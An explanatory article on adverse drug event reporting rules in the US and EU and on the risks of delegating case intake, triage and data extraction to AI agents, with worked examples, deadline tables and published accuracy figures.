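# Risks of delegating adverse drug event reporting to autonomous AI agents

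## How a suspected side effect becomes a safety report

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines. Its basic record is the individual case safety report, or case report, a structured account of one patient's suspected reaction that drug companies and regulators exchange electronically. Companies must collect and assess these reports and send many of them to regulators within fixed deadlines. For decades people did nearly all of this by hand. Software now does parts of it, and vendors sell AI agents to do the whole sequence. These agents are systems built on a language model that choose and carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one. How much of this work a company can safely delegate depends on what each step involves and what can go wrong.

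An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence in a person who has taken a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. An adverse drug reaction is an adverse event that the medicine is at least suspected of causing.

### Why regulators need reports after approval

Clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal rare harms. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) examines 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had taken a medicine before its approval was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. An international guideline from 1994 recommends that at least 1,000 people take a long-term medicine for a non-life-threatening disease before approval, but only 100 of them need to take it for a full year.

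If a drug causes severe liver injury in one user out of 10,000, a trial programme of 1,787 people has about a 16% chance of including even one such patient (1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,787). With 333 people, the chance is about 3%. A single case in a trial can easily be mistaken for coincidence. Trials also have strict entry criteria, so older patients on several other medicines may not take the drug until after approval.

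A single well-documented report can lead to stronger warnings on a drug, as happened with the menopause drug Veozah (fezolinetant). The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in May 2023 with a label that already mentioned raised liver blood tests. The agency then received a report of a patient who developed jaundice, itching and dark urine within 40 days of starting the drug, with one liver enzyme at more than ten times the normal level. The prescriber looked for other causes and found none, and the patient recovered after stopping the drug. After reviewing that case, FDA (2024) added a warning about liver injury in September and raised it to a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, in December. The report was persuasive because it included the timing, the laboratory values, the search for other causes and the outcome.

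Most reports contain far less information. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) found that 38.5% of the 32.8 million reports in the US system in March 2026 did not give the patient's age. The reports also cannot be used to calculate how common a reaction is, because the database does not hold the number of people who took each drug. They can supply a signal, which is information suggesting a new or changed link between a drug and an event that deserves investigation.

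### Who sends reports, and where they go

Patients, doctors, nurses and pharmacists can report a suspected side effect to the company that sells the drug or directly to a regulator. In the US, direct reports go through the MedWatch programme, and manufacturers submit reports separately, according to Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*. Lakhan found that 48.8% of US reports came from health professionals and 48.0% from consumers. But the dashboard counts manufacturers' submissions under health professionals, so the first figure probably overstates the share that clinicians send in themselves.

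Several people usually handle each report inside a company. *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* describes the process at Bayer France. A local pharmacovigilance officer turns the phone call, letter or email into a source document and adds it to the company's database. An evaluator in the global team analyses it, and the local officer then decides which follow-up questions to ask the reporter.

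US reports go to FDA's Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), formerly FAERS. European reports go to EudraVigilance, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), 1,174 companies sent post-approval reports there in 2025, and the agency forwarded 658,743 reports to the World Health Organization, whose global database, VigiBase, pools reports from over 100 countries. A mistake in one company's report can therefore appear in several databases.

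### One report, step by step

In this invented example, a nurse emails a drug company about a 62-year-old woman who was hospitalized with jaundice 14 days after starting the company's new drug. She had recently taken an antibiotic that can also harm the liver. She improved after stopping the new drug. The drug's label lists raised liver enzymes but no other liver problem.

A person or a program first has to recognise the email as a safety report among the complaints and product questions in the same mailbox. The next step is to check whether the report is valid. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* lists the four minimum elements of a valid case: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event. The nurse's email has all four. The legal deadline runs from day zero, the day the company,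 or someone acting for it, first has this minimum information.

Data entry turns the email into a record. The woman's age and sex, the dates, both medicines, the hospital stay and the recovery each go into their own field, and a written narrative describes the clinical events in order. Whoever enters the data must decide whether to list the antibiotic as a second suspect or just as another medicine she was taking.

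Next, a coder translates the nurse's words into terms from MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary for reactions, so that "yellow skin" in one report and "icterus" in another count as the same reaction. The choice of term matters because "jaundice" and "liver enzymes raised" are both liver terms, but only one of them is on the label. The company also searches for duplicates, meaning separate records of the same event in the same patient. The woman's daughter may have phoned the company, for example, or her hospital doctor may have written to the regulator.

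Two judgements now determine how soon the report is due: whether the case is serious and whether the reaction is expected. Seriousness is defined by a legal list of outcomes, such as death, danger to life, hospitalisation, disability or birth defect, and is distinct from severity. The woman's case is serious because she was hospitalised. A reaction is expected if the drug's reference safety information already describes its nature and severity. Her jaundice is unexpected because it is a visible sign of a liver or bile problem, whereas raised enzymes are a laboratory finding that a patient may never notice. A serious and unexpected reaction generally requires an expedited report, usually within 15 calendar days.

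Causality assessment is a judgement of how likely it is that the drug caused the event in a particular patient. For the woman with jaundice, the evidence is mixed. The 14-day interval is plausible, and her recovery after stopping the drug suggests that it was the cause. However, the antibiotic could also have caused the jaundice, and the email does not give the date of her last dose.

A second person then checks the finished record against the email, and the company sends the record in an international electronic format. The order of steps varies by company, and some sort cases by urgency before entering any data. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) puts quality review before medical assessment in its outline of the process. The paper comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a Geneva body whose working group on AI includes regulators,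 companies and academics.

After submission, the company asks the nurse for the liver test results, the antibiotic dates and any tests for viral hepatitis. Her answers go into a new version of the report and may change the causality judgement. Because one case can produce several reports, EudraVigilance received 1,765,581 post-approval reports in 2025 for about 1.13 million individual cases.

### The volume of reports

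Lakhan counted 2,081,379 reports to the US system in 2025, a figure that will rise as late reports arrive. The US and European totals overlap because companies report many cases to both authorities. Nearly two thirds of EudraVigilance's 2025 reports concerned patients outside the European Economic Area.

Companies today are strained less by growth in reporting than by its volume, which amounts to millions of documents a year, many with deadlines. Writers on automation usually point to growth, and *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) notes that the 2025 US total was nearly three times that of 2011. But most of the rise is several years old. Lakhan's yearly figures climb from 1.2 million in 2014 to 2.1 million in 2018, then range between 2.1 and 2.4 million. European volume grew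 by only 0.5% in 2025. *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* describes the checks for completeness, duplicates and priority as labour-intensive, and manual review alone as increasingly hard to sustain.

Automation is also attractive because it could save money. But in the concept note on its *Working groups* page, CIOMS warns that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could remove the value that people add, above all in judging individual cases.

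### From fixed rules to agents

"Automation" in this field covers tools that differ greatly in how much they decide.

The simplest automated tools follow rules that a person wrote in advance. *A national pharmacovigilance centre perspective on pandemic preparedness* describes the web form that the Dutch centre, Lareb, used during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. The form listed common reactions such as fever and headache. Software coded the listed reactions to MedDRA automatically, and trained staff coded whatever people typed in their own words. Other rule-based programs click through a company's existing software as a clerk would, for example to import cases. Rule-based tools are predictable, but they can handle only what their designers foresaw.

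Single-task models learn one job from data. They find likely duplicate reports in VigiBase and the US database, and the Swedish regulator uses one to sort incoming reports. Their output is typically a score or a category, so testers can measure it against known answers. CIOMS notes that rule-based duplicate checks perform less well but remain more common because they are easier to set up.

A large language model, an AI model trained on text to read and write language, can handle less structured tasks. At Bayer France, one drafts the follow-up letter to the reporter, and the pharmacovigilance officer reads the draft and edits it where necessary. If the draft includes a pointless question for the nurse about her patient, the officer can delete the question before the nurse sees it.

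An agent also acts on its own output. After receiving the nurse's email, an agent with the right permissions could search the safety database for duplicates, check the label, decide that jaundice is unexpected, write the narrative, submit the report and email the nurse. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, one result may rest on dozens or even thousands of model outputs that the user never sees, so the supervisor has to oversee a workflow instead of checking an answer.

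However, a product called an "agent" may still leave decisions to a person. Lopez and colleagues built a system of four agents to help assess whether a drug caused an adverse event. The agents searched the literature, checked the drug label, classified the event and reasoned about the clinical picture, but a human assessor read their reasoning and assigned the scores. Because the results measure how a person performed with the agents' help, they would be weak evidence for letting the agents score alone.

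### In the loop and on the loop

When such a system has a human in the loop, a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect. When it has a human on the loop, the system decides by itself while people monitor it and check some or all of its results. CIOMS takes its formal definitions from the European Commission. The first term requires the "capability" for human intervention in every decision cycle, and the second requires it during design and monitoring. Both definitions can be met even if no one ever intervenes. CIOMS notes that the boundaries between the terms vary from source to source.

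In the jaundice case, a safety physician who is in the loop sees the proposed label comparison and agrees that the reaction is unexpected before the report goes out. If the physician is on the loop instead, the agent makes that decision and moves on. The physician might see the case on Friday in a sample of the week's output, or might never see it. By then, the agent has already sent the report to the regulator, or has put it in the slower queue and several days of the deadline have passed.

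### Two kinds of error

One kind of error in this process is losing or delaying a true report. Software might file the nurse's email as a product question, or treat jaundice as covered by "raised liver enzymes" and so remove the case from expedited reporting. Other reports will make up for the loss if the side effect is common, but there may be few others if it is rare. The Veozah warning followed the review of a single case.

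The other kind of error adds false information to the record. The system may invent a case from an email that described no reaction, count the woman twice, code her jaundice as liver failure, or leave out the antibiotic, which makes the new drug look like the only possible cause. Enough such records can frighten patients away from a drug they need or lead investigators to pursue a danger that does not exist.

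A false record is usually easier to discover than a missing one, because it is in the database, where a reviewer can compare it with the nurse's email. If the software filed that email as a product question, there is no case to review, and someone has to search the rejected mail to learn about the woman.

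## What must be reported, by when, and who is responsible

If software files the nurse's email as a product question, the legal deadline for reporting her patient's jaundice still applies. A few legal texts set that deadline and define the facts that trigger it.

In the US, section 314.80 of title 21 of the federal regulations, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, covers marketed drugs. Section 312.32, *IND safety reporting*, covers clinical trials. An IND, or investigational new drug application, is the filing that allows a sponsor to test a drug in people. The current text of both sections is in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

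In the EU, Directive 2001/83/EC contains the main duties for marketed medicines, and Implementing Regulation 520/2012 sets out how companies must organise the work. Regulation 536/2014 governs clinical trials. Module VI of EMA's guidance on good pharmacovigilance practice (GVP) covers case reports.

Regulators and industry agree on common standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its guideline on safety reports after a drug is approved is E2D(R1), which the European Medicines Agency published as *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025).

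Several of these texts changed in 2026. Amendments to Regulation 520/2012 have applied since 12 February. In March, FDA issued the international guideline as final US guidance, *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026). The international guideline took effect in the EU on 18 March, and the European Medicines Agency's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026) gave companies until 18 September to adapt. Module VI is due for revision, but the existing version still sets out the EU's regional requirements. In late August, the European Medicines Agency's *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* page listed no module under public consultation. The EU has also been working on a wider reform of its pharmaceutical law, but the EU deadlines below come from the directive that applies today.

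### Which reports qualify

The four elements of a valid case are easier to satisfy than they sound. Under Module VI, a patient is identifiable if the report gives even one descriptor, such as age, sex or initials, so "a 62-year-old woman" is enough. The descriptor serves to establish that a real person exists, and the US rule calls for a code instead of the patient's name. If an element is missing, the company cannot submit the case yet, but it must try to obtain the missing information.

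The US definition of an "adverse drug experience" covers more than symptoms. It includes overdose, abuse, withdrawal and any "failure of expected pharmacological action", so an email complaining that the tablets didn't work describes an adverse experience. The international guideline groups medication errors, off-label use and exposure during pregnancy as "other observations". Whether a company must report them when no harm followed depends on regional rules. Software that searches only for symptoms would miss all of these.

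Most of the seriousness criteria are outcomes that a report may state outright, such as a death or a hospital stay. An event is life-threatening if the patient was at risk of dying from it as it happened. A mild allergic reaction does not qualify just because a more severe one might have been fatal. The last criterion, an "important medical event", is much less definite. Such an event can be serious without any of the other outcomes if, in medical judgement, it put the patient in jeopardy and might have needed treatment to prevent one of them. The US rule gives the example of convulsions that do not lead to a hospital stay.

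Under the US rule, an event is unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than the one on the label, so a related condition on the label does not automatically make an event expected. In the rule's own example, hepatic necrosis (death of liver tissue) is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes or hepatitis. This example does not settle the nurse's case, which involves jaundice rather than necrosis, but it suggests that the jaundice is also unexpected.

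The European Medicines Agency text of E2D(R1) adds three rules that matter for anyone automating this step. A company that is unsure whether a reaction is expected must treat it as unexpected. A labelled reaction counts as unexpected if the patient died of it, unless the label specifically mentions deaths. A warning about a whole class of drugs does not automatically make the reaction expected for every drug in the class. The comparison also uses regional or local labelling, so the same case can be expected in one country and unexpected in another.

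### The deadlines

Expectedness affects the reporting deadline for a marketed drug in the US but not in the EU. US law requires 15-day reports only for events that are both serious and unexpected. Directive 2001/83/EC gives companies 15 days to report any serious suspected reaction, whether or not the label mentions it, and 90 days to report non-serious ones. According to the European Medicines Agency's *EudraVigilance* page, serious reactions go to that database wherever they occur, but non-serious ones only if they occurred in the European Economic Area.

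| What the company has | Deadline | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| US, marketed drug: serious and unexpected event | 15 calendar days | the company first receives the information |
| US, marketed drug: other events that need a periodic report | Quarterly for three years after approval, then yearly | the reporting period closes (30 days to file a quarterly report, 60 for a yearly one) |
| US, marketed drug: new information on a 15-day case | 15 calendar days | the company receives the new information |
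| EU, marketed drug: serious suspected reaction | 15 days | the company gains knowledge of the event |
| EU, marketed drug: non-serious suspected reaction in the EEA | 90 days | the company gains knowledge of the event |
| EU, marketed drug: significant new information | 15 or 90 days again | the company receives the new information |
| US trial: unexpected suspected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening | 7 calendar days | the sponsor first receives the information |
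| US trial: other serious and unexpected suspected reaction | 15 calendar days | the sponsor determines that the case qualifies |
| US trial: relevant new information | As soon as it is available | the information becomes available |
| EU trial: unexpected suspected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening | 7 days | the sponsor becomes aware of the reaction |
| EU trial: other serious and unexpected suspected reaction | 15 days | the sponsor becomes aware of the reaction |

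A wrong classification can delay a case by far more than the few days between an early report and a late one. If software wrongly treats the jaundice as expected and the woman lives in the US, the case goes into the periodic report. If the email arrived on the first day of a quarter, FDA might not receive the case for about four months. For a drug that has been on the market for more than three years, the wait could reach 14 months.

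The same mistake is worse for a patient outside the US. The periodic reporting requirement does not cover foreign marketing experience, apart from information about 15-day reports, so a foreign case that software wrongly marks as expected might never reach FDA as an individual report. The EU has a similar gap when software misjudges seriousness. If it marks a case as non-serious and the patient lives outside the European Economic Area, the company has no duty to send the case to EudraVigilance.

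Under the US rule, the company's duties continue after the first report. It must promptly investigate every 15-day case, and if it cannot get more information, it should keep a record of its failed attempts. An agent that emails the nurse once and closes the case after a week without a reply would need to record that attempt.

### How day zero is fixed

Under Module VI, the reporting clock starts when any of the company's personnel, including sales representatives and contractors, becomes aware of the minimum information. EPHMRA (2026), the European association for pharmaceutical market research, lists marketing, sales and market access staff, subcontractors and other third parties among those with reporting duties. If a market researcher hears about a side effect in an interview on Tuesday, the clock therefore starts that day, even if the safety department learns of it a week later.

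The source of the information also matters. E2D(R1) has different starting points for three places where a company might find a case:

- On a website, app or other digital platform that the company controls, the clock starts when someone posts enough information for a valid case. The company must screen its platforms often enough to meet the deadline.
- On a platform that the company does not control, it has no general duty to search. If it reviews posts there for its own purposes, the clock starts when the company, or a third party acting for it, identifies a reportable case in them.
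- In the scientific literature, the clock starts when the company or its contractor identifies enough information in an article, unless regional rules differ.

In each case, if the first message lacks one of the four elements, day zero moves to the day the company receives the missing element. If an agent checking the report's validity overlooks the woman's age and sex, declares the report incomplete and writes to the nurse for details, it will probably record day zero as the date of the nurse's reply instead of the correct date, when her first email arrived.

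Under US law, a manufacturer, packer or distributor that is named on the label but does not hold the approval can either report to FDA itself or pass serious cases to the approval holder within five calendar days. The approval holder then has 15 days from receipt to report, so a case can lawfully take up to 20 days to reach FDA by this route. A company should not assume that hiring a call centre or an AI vendor gives it the extra five days, because both act on the company's behalf.

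### Where a causal judgement decides, and where it does not

The nurse's email is a spontaneous report because she contacted the company on her own initiative. The company must report the event even if it concludes that its drug was not the cause. Under E2D(R1), a spontaneously reported event counts as an adverse drug reaction even if the relationship to the drug is "unknown or unstated". The 2010 EU directive that Lexploria reproduces likewise treats suspicion as sufficient reason for reporting. If the company's physician is convinced that the antibiotic caused the jaundice, the physician can say so in the report.

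Module VI allows one exception. A case is not valid if the reporter explicitly rules out a causal link and the company agrees, because the case then lacks a suspected reaction. The exception does not apply if the reporter says nothing about the cause.

Different rules apply to solicited reports, which come from organised data collection, such as a study, a registry or a patient support programme in which nurses phone people about their treatment. People in such programmes mention many illnesses because someone asks, so each case needs a causality assessment before the company decides whether to report it. For studies of marketed drugs, the US rule requires a 15-day report only if the company concludes there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused the event.

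Reporting in trials of investigational drugs also depends on causality, and eCFR gives specific guidance on what counts as evidence. One case may be enough if the event is rare and has a strong known association with drugs, such as hepatic injury. One or more cases may also be enough if drugs do not commonly cause the event but it is otherwise uncommon among the people taking the drug, such as a torn tendon. For events that are common among the trial's patients regardless of the drug, such as complications of the disease under study, the sponsor should compare rates between the treated group and a control group, which an agent that sees one case at a time could not do.

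The EU and US differ on who decides whether a trial drug may have caused an adverse event. Under the EU trials regulation, the sponsor may not downgrade the investigator's opinion that the drug could be responsible. If the two disagree, the report must include both views. Under the US rule, the sponsor decides, and it must report an event as a suspected reaction only if there is evidence of a causal link.

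The same case of jaundice can therefore lead to different duties:

- If the nurse simply writes to the company, it must report the case.
- If the nurse works in the company's patient support programme, the duty depends on a causality assessment.
- If a hospital doctor publishes the case and explicitly says that the new drug was not responsible, E2D(R1) tells the company not to report it.

An agent would have to identify where a message came from to apply the right rule. The 2026 changes make this harder for a while. Until now, EU guidance treated every reaction from a patient support programme as solicited. Under the new definition, a service that only delivers medicine to patients' homes is usually not a support programme, and reactions that patients report to it count as spontaneous. But the European Medicines Agency lets companies choose whether to apply the new definition to programmes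 that began before 18 September 2026. Reports from two identical delivery services at the same company may therefore need different handling because only one service started before that date.

### Who answers for a failure

The company that holds the marketing authorisation is legally responsible for reporting adverse drug events. It may hire others to do the work, but the European Medicines Agency's *Pre-authorisation guidance* states that the company "remains responsible" for all its obligations. Buying an AI agent from a vendor would not transfer that responsibility to the vendor.

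EU law also requires each company to name a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, who must live and work in the EU. According to SPOT's *Responsible person for pharmacovigilance system*, a Slovenian government page, this person is permanently available and sets up and maintains the system for collecting suspected reactions. They also need enough authority to keep the system's master file accurate. This file describes the whole pharmacovigilance system to inspectors, including the sites where people collect and evaluate cases and enter them in the database.

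The qualified person does not have to read each case, which is compatible with a good deal of automation. But because they are responsible for the system, they must understand an agent well enough to vouch for the process around it, including the messages it discards.

The US has no equivalent post. Its rule makes the company responsible and requires written procedures for receiving, evaluating and reporting adverse experiences. In an older inspection programme, archived online in 2004, FDA told inspectors that qualified personnel must investigate and evaluate these events. Inspectors who found serious deficiencies were to check staff numbers and qualifications, "especially if the firm utilizes computerized reporting", so the concern that software might stand in for competent staff dates back to at least 2004.

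GVP calls for a contract whenever a partner has a direct or indirect impact on the pharmacovigilance system, according to *When is a Pharmacovigilance Agreement PVA required for a Marketing Authorization Holder* (2023), a paper from Medicines for Europe, the generic drug industry's trade association. A vendor whose agent reads incoming safety mail would easily meet that test.

The February 2026 amendments, contained in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), make the EU's rules on such contracts more specific. A subcontract must set out each party's role, how the parties exchange safety data, and the arrangements for audits and inspections. The contractor must agree to both, and regulators may inspect it even if the contract doesn't mention inspections. The contractor also needs the company's written consent before it passes any pharmacovigilance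 task to someone else.

That last rule is hard to apply to AI products because many vendors build their agents on a language model that another firm develops and runs. If the model provider counts as performing a pharmacovigilance task, the vendor needs written consent to use it, and the provider must accept audits and inspections. If the model counts as a tool, like a database program, the duty applies to the vendor but not the provider. The regulation does not define the boundary, so a drug company would be wise to settle the matter in the contract before an inspector raises it.

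### Records and computer systems

US companies must keep for ten years the records of all adverse drug experiences known to them, including raw data and correspondence. In the EU, Regulation 520/2012 requires companies to keep the records on each medicine for as long as its authorisation lasts and for at least ten years afterwards. They must also be able to trace each report through the process.

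The nurse's email and any message an agent sends her clearly belong in those records. It is less clear whether the agent's instructions and intermediate outputs do, but without them a company might be unable to explain why its system classified the jaundice as expected. If the company deletes rejected mail after three months, including everything its software marked as a product question, it may destroy the only evidence of a missed case.

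The computer systems used for reporting must be fit for the job. In the US, 21 CFR Part 11 requires companies to validate systems that hold mandatory electronic records by showing that they work accurately, reliably and as intended. They also need time-stamped audit trails showing who created, changed or deleted each record. In the EU, the pharmacovigilance system master file must describe the systems that receive, store and report safety information and assess whether each is fit for its purpose. These requirements predate language models but apply to AI agents too. Regulators have begun to add guidance specific to AI.

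### What happens when companies fail

FDA may withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to keep the required records or make the required reports. For medicines with an EU-wide authorisation, the European Commission can fine the company up to 5% of its annual turnover in the EU for similar failures.

In 2012 EMA announced one of the largest known reporting failures. British inspectors had found that Roche collected about 80,000 reports from a US patient support programme but never evaluated them for possible side effects. The reports included 15,161 deaths. Many of the patients were seriously ill, and nobody knew whether the drugs had contributed. EMA opened an infringement procedure that October. A year later, its review found that the missing reports did not change the balance of benefits and risks for the medicines concerned.

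Roche had received and stored the information but had no step in which someone checked whether each record described a suspected reaction. An agent that sorts safety reports into the wrong category could produce the same kind of backlog much faster.

Individuals, as well as companies, can face criminal charges over missing reports. In 1985 Eli Lilly pleaded guilty in the US to misdemeanour charges of failing to tell FDA about four deaths and six illnesses among people taking its arthritis drug Oraflex. The court fined the company $25,000, a small sum even then. A former chief medical officer pleaded no contest to related charges and was fined $15,000.

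### When an agent reads the email first

Suppose the nurse's email reaches the company's safety mailbox late on Friday 5 June 2026. An agent reads it within seconds and puts it in a queue, which an employee opens on Monday 8 June. The report is due on Saturday 20 June if day zero is Friday, or on 23 June if day zero is Monday.

In the US, the 15 days run from "initial receipt of the information by the applicant", which is fairly clearly Friday, when the company received the email. It makes no difference whether a person, a program or nobody read it that night.

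The EU wording leaves a little more room for argument, but the clock probably still starts on Friday. Under the directive, it starts on the day the company "gained knowledge" of the event, and Module VI refers to the attention of personnel and contractors. An agent is neither, so a company could claim that it knew nothing until Monday. That claim is weak, because a human contractor on the night shift would have started the clock on Friday, and it would be odd if a company could gain three days by replacing that contractor with software. The rule for company-run platforms also supports Friday, since that clock starts when something is posted, before anyone has read it. By the same rule, a patient who describes a side effect to the company's own chatbot on a Saturday night would start the clock that day.

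The gap widens if the agent misfiles the email as a product question and an auditor finds it on 20 July. The report is already 30 days late counting from receipt, but the company would still have 15 days if the count began when a person discovered the email. Counting from discovery would also give companies more time when their software performed worse. A company should therefore take day zero from the mail server's time stamp and submit the case at once. The US report has a field for the date the company received the information. If an agent enters the date of human review there, the late report will appear punctual to the regulator.

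Compliance is harder to check for searches outside the company's own channels. For literature and outside platforms, the reporting period starts only when the company or its contractor identifies a case. Identification by an agent presumably counts, since the company chose to search with one. But if the agent overlooks a case in a journal article, no one has identified it and the period does not start. The company must still review its search results without undue delay, yet an inspector who checks only whether reports were sent on time would find nothing wrong.

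In US trials, the 15-day reporting period begins when the sponsor "determines" that a case qualifies. If the sponsor lets an agent make that determination, the period begins when the agent decides. If a physician must confirm it, the period begins when the physician does so, although the sponsor must still review safety information promptly. The seven-day period for fatal and life-threatening reactions instead runs from first receipt, so it includes any days a case waits for a person to look at it.

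## Receiving reports and extracting the facts

The reporting clock usually starts when a message reaches the company, so the software must first detect that the message describes an adverse event. An email is already text, but a phone call needs transcription and a scanned form needs optical character recognition, which turns an image of writing into characters. A language model then receives the text with written instructions and produces the required output, such as a yes or no, a filled-in template, an English translation or a narrative. Errors from the earlier conversion carry over, so if the scanning software turns "1 mg" into "7 mg", the model will record the wrong dose even if it copies the text perfectly.

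Companies tried to automate this work well before today's language models. *Innovation in Pharmacovigilance* (2019) describes a Pfizer pilot that compared systems from three commercial vendors. The pilot confirmed that AI could help extract facts from source documents and judge whether a case was valid. Based on the scores, one vendor's system was the best candidate for further work.

The pilot also tested training the systems on fields already in the safety database, because marking up source documents by hand is slow and expensive. Pfizer found this workable, but the systems could learn to repeat errors in the database. If staff had often entered the date of a phone call as the date of the reaction, a system trained on their entries would learn to do the same, and a test against those entries would score the wrong date as correct.

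Interest in using AI to manage case reports is still growing. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists it among the new uses of AI that companies raised with regulators in 2025. European regulators also have their own tools for screening the literature for adverse reactions.

### Recognising an adverse event

The typical failure at this step is missing an adverse event in a message about something else. A nurse might write mainly to ask whether the tablets need refrigeration, then add in her last line that one patient "went yellow" and is now in hospital. A program that assigns each message to a single category could reasonably file this one under storage questions.

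Testers describe this kind of performance with three numbers. Precision is the share of flagged messages that contain an adverse event. Recall is the share of messages with an adverse event that the software flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 messages, 120 of which contain an adverse event, and tries two programs on them:

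| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 144 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 108 | 90 |
| False alarms | 36 | 10 |
| Reports missed | 12 | 30 |
| Precision | 75% | 90% |
| Recall | 90% | 75% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The F1 scores are identical, but Program B misses 30 reports and Program A misses 12. Program A is the better choice here because a person can dismiss a false alarm in a minute or two, while the company may never get another chance to catch a missed report.

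Precision also depends on how common adverse events are in the material. The review *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* cites a hospital study in which a language model had a recall of about 95% and wrongly flagged about 6% of the visits without an event. But its precision was only about 15%, which implies that roughly one visit in 100 involved the event. With the same two error rates, precision in the 1,000-message mailbox would be about 68%. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how common adverse events were in the messages used to measure it.

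The best result for journal articles comes from GSK. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, Glaser, Raghu and colleagues gave a commercial model 89 abstracts that a specialist had already assessed. The model correctly sorted all 89, including the 25 that contained an adverse event. It also made no mistakes in finding pregnancy information in the abstracts or possible safety signals in the full articles. The batch took 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 890 minutes by hand.

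Twenty-five positive abstracts are too few to show that misses are rare. A model that misses 11% of adverse events would have about a 5% chance of finding all 25. Glaser and colleagues do not name the model, so another company could not repeat the test or tell whether a later version behaves the same way. Adverse events are also easier to find in abstracts than in email, because abstracts use standard medical terms and usually put the adverse event at the centre of the text.

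Models also do well when they look for one known event. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviews 83 studies published between January 2022 and March 2026. In one, small open models from 2023 and 2024 searched hospital records for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and found 87.5% to 100% of the cases. Screening a company's safety mailbox is harder because a message could report any event, including that the drug did not work.

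The available figures for phone calls come from IQVIA, which sells software called Vigilance Detect. IQVIA says one customer ran more than 130,000 audio files through the software in one year. The software transcribes each call and flags passages that may describe an adverse event, so that reviewers can skip the rest. IQVIA reports a transcription accuracy of 99%, but this doesn't measure the share of adverse events the software finds. If it means that 99% of words are correct, the transcript of a ten-minute, 1,500-word call would contain about 15 wrong words, possibly including the name of the drug.

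### Looking for missed reports

Missed reports are harder to find than wrong fields. In Program A, a reviewer can check every field by comparing 144 records with their source messages.

The 12 missed reports are among the 856 messages that Program A rejected. An auditor who reads 50 of these at random has a 48% chance of finding none of the 12. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to read about 190. The fewer reports the software misses, the larger this sample has to be, because missed reports make up a smaller share of the rejected messages.

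Randomly sampling rejected messages is a poor way to recover individual reports, but over several months it can show roughly how many the software misses. A company is more likely to find missed reports if it checks long messages, messages that name a drug and a body part, and messages that the software only narrowly rejected. It can also insert test messages containing known adverse events and count how many the software detects. Both methods are better at finding the kinds of missed report that someone has already thought of.

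### Checking the four elements

After recognising an event, the software has to check the message for the four elements of a valid case. People often supply these indirectly. "My mother came out in a rash" arguably identifies a patient, because it gives her sex. A model that requires a name or an age could wrongly classify the report as incomplete. It could also fill a gap with a guess, which is more likely if the template has no option for "not stated".

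In 2026, Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues at Evidence Prime, a Polish company, tested a group of AI agents on this step in *From Text to Signal*. They used 71 publications in which experienced reviewers had marked the suspected drugs, and set 50 aside for the final test. The agents produced one record per publication, with supporting quotations, their location and a brief reason for each answer. The F1 score was 80%.

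That score covers only the suspected drug. The team has not yet tested the other three elements, so the result does not show how well the agents identify a complete valid case. Nowak and colleagues also do not name the underlying model.

Most of the reported failures (82%) came from articles about several patients, where the agents did not capture every pairing of patient and drug. Each patient is a separate case, so the agents could produce three reports from an article about five patients and the work would look complete. In other articles, the agents merged two cancer drugs into a single entry, "ipilimumab/nivolumab", which a search for either drug's exact name would miss.

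The agents also left out suspected drugs when the article only implied a link or expressed doubt about it. This standard is stricter than the reporting rules, which require only a suspicion.

### Extracting the fields

The most detailed industry figures come from a worked example in the appendix to the CIOMS report on AI. A drug company used GPT-4, released in March 2023, to fill in the fields of a case report. Software first converted the source documents to a common format. GPT-4 then received a template listing each field, with hints about where to find the information, and another program matched its answers to the permitted values. An earlier method that picked out names and terms without a language model had not consistently improved the work.

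The company scored how well the extracted fields matched the correct values. Scores ranged from 85% to 100% for clinical study reports, from 60% to 100% for patient support programmes, and from 67% to 100% for literature cases, though there were too few literature cases for reliable statistics. The lowest scores came from the kind of programme records that Roche left unevaluated before 2012.

Four experienced professionals then processed cases either entirely by hand or with fields that GPT-4 had filled in. The prefilled fields saved them about 20 minutes per case, or 39%. On average, GPT-4 extracted 69.4 data points per case, and the professionals corrected 2.4 of them.

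That is an error rate of about 3.5% per data point, but most cases would still contain an error. If errors were independent, only about 9% of cases would have none (0.965^69.4). The real share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in difficult documents. The 2.4 is a count of corrections, so it excludes any mistakes the professionals missed. According to CIOMS, a person checked every output in this project.

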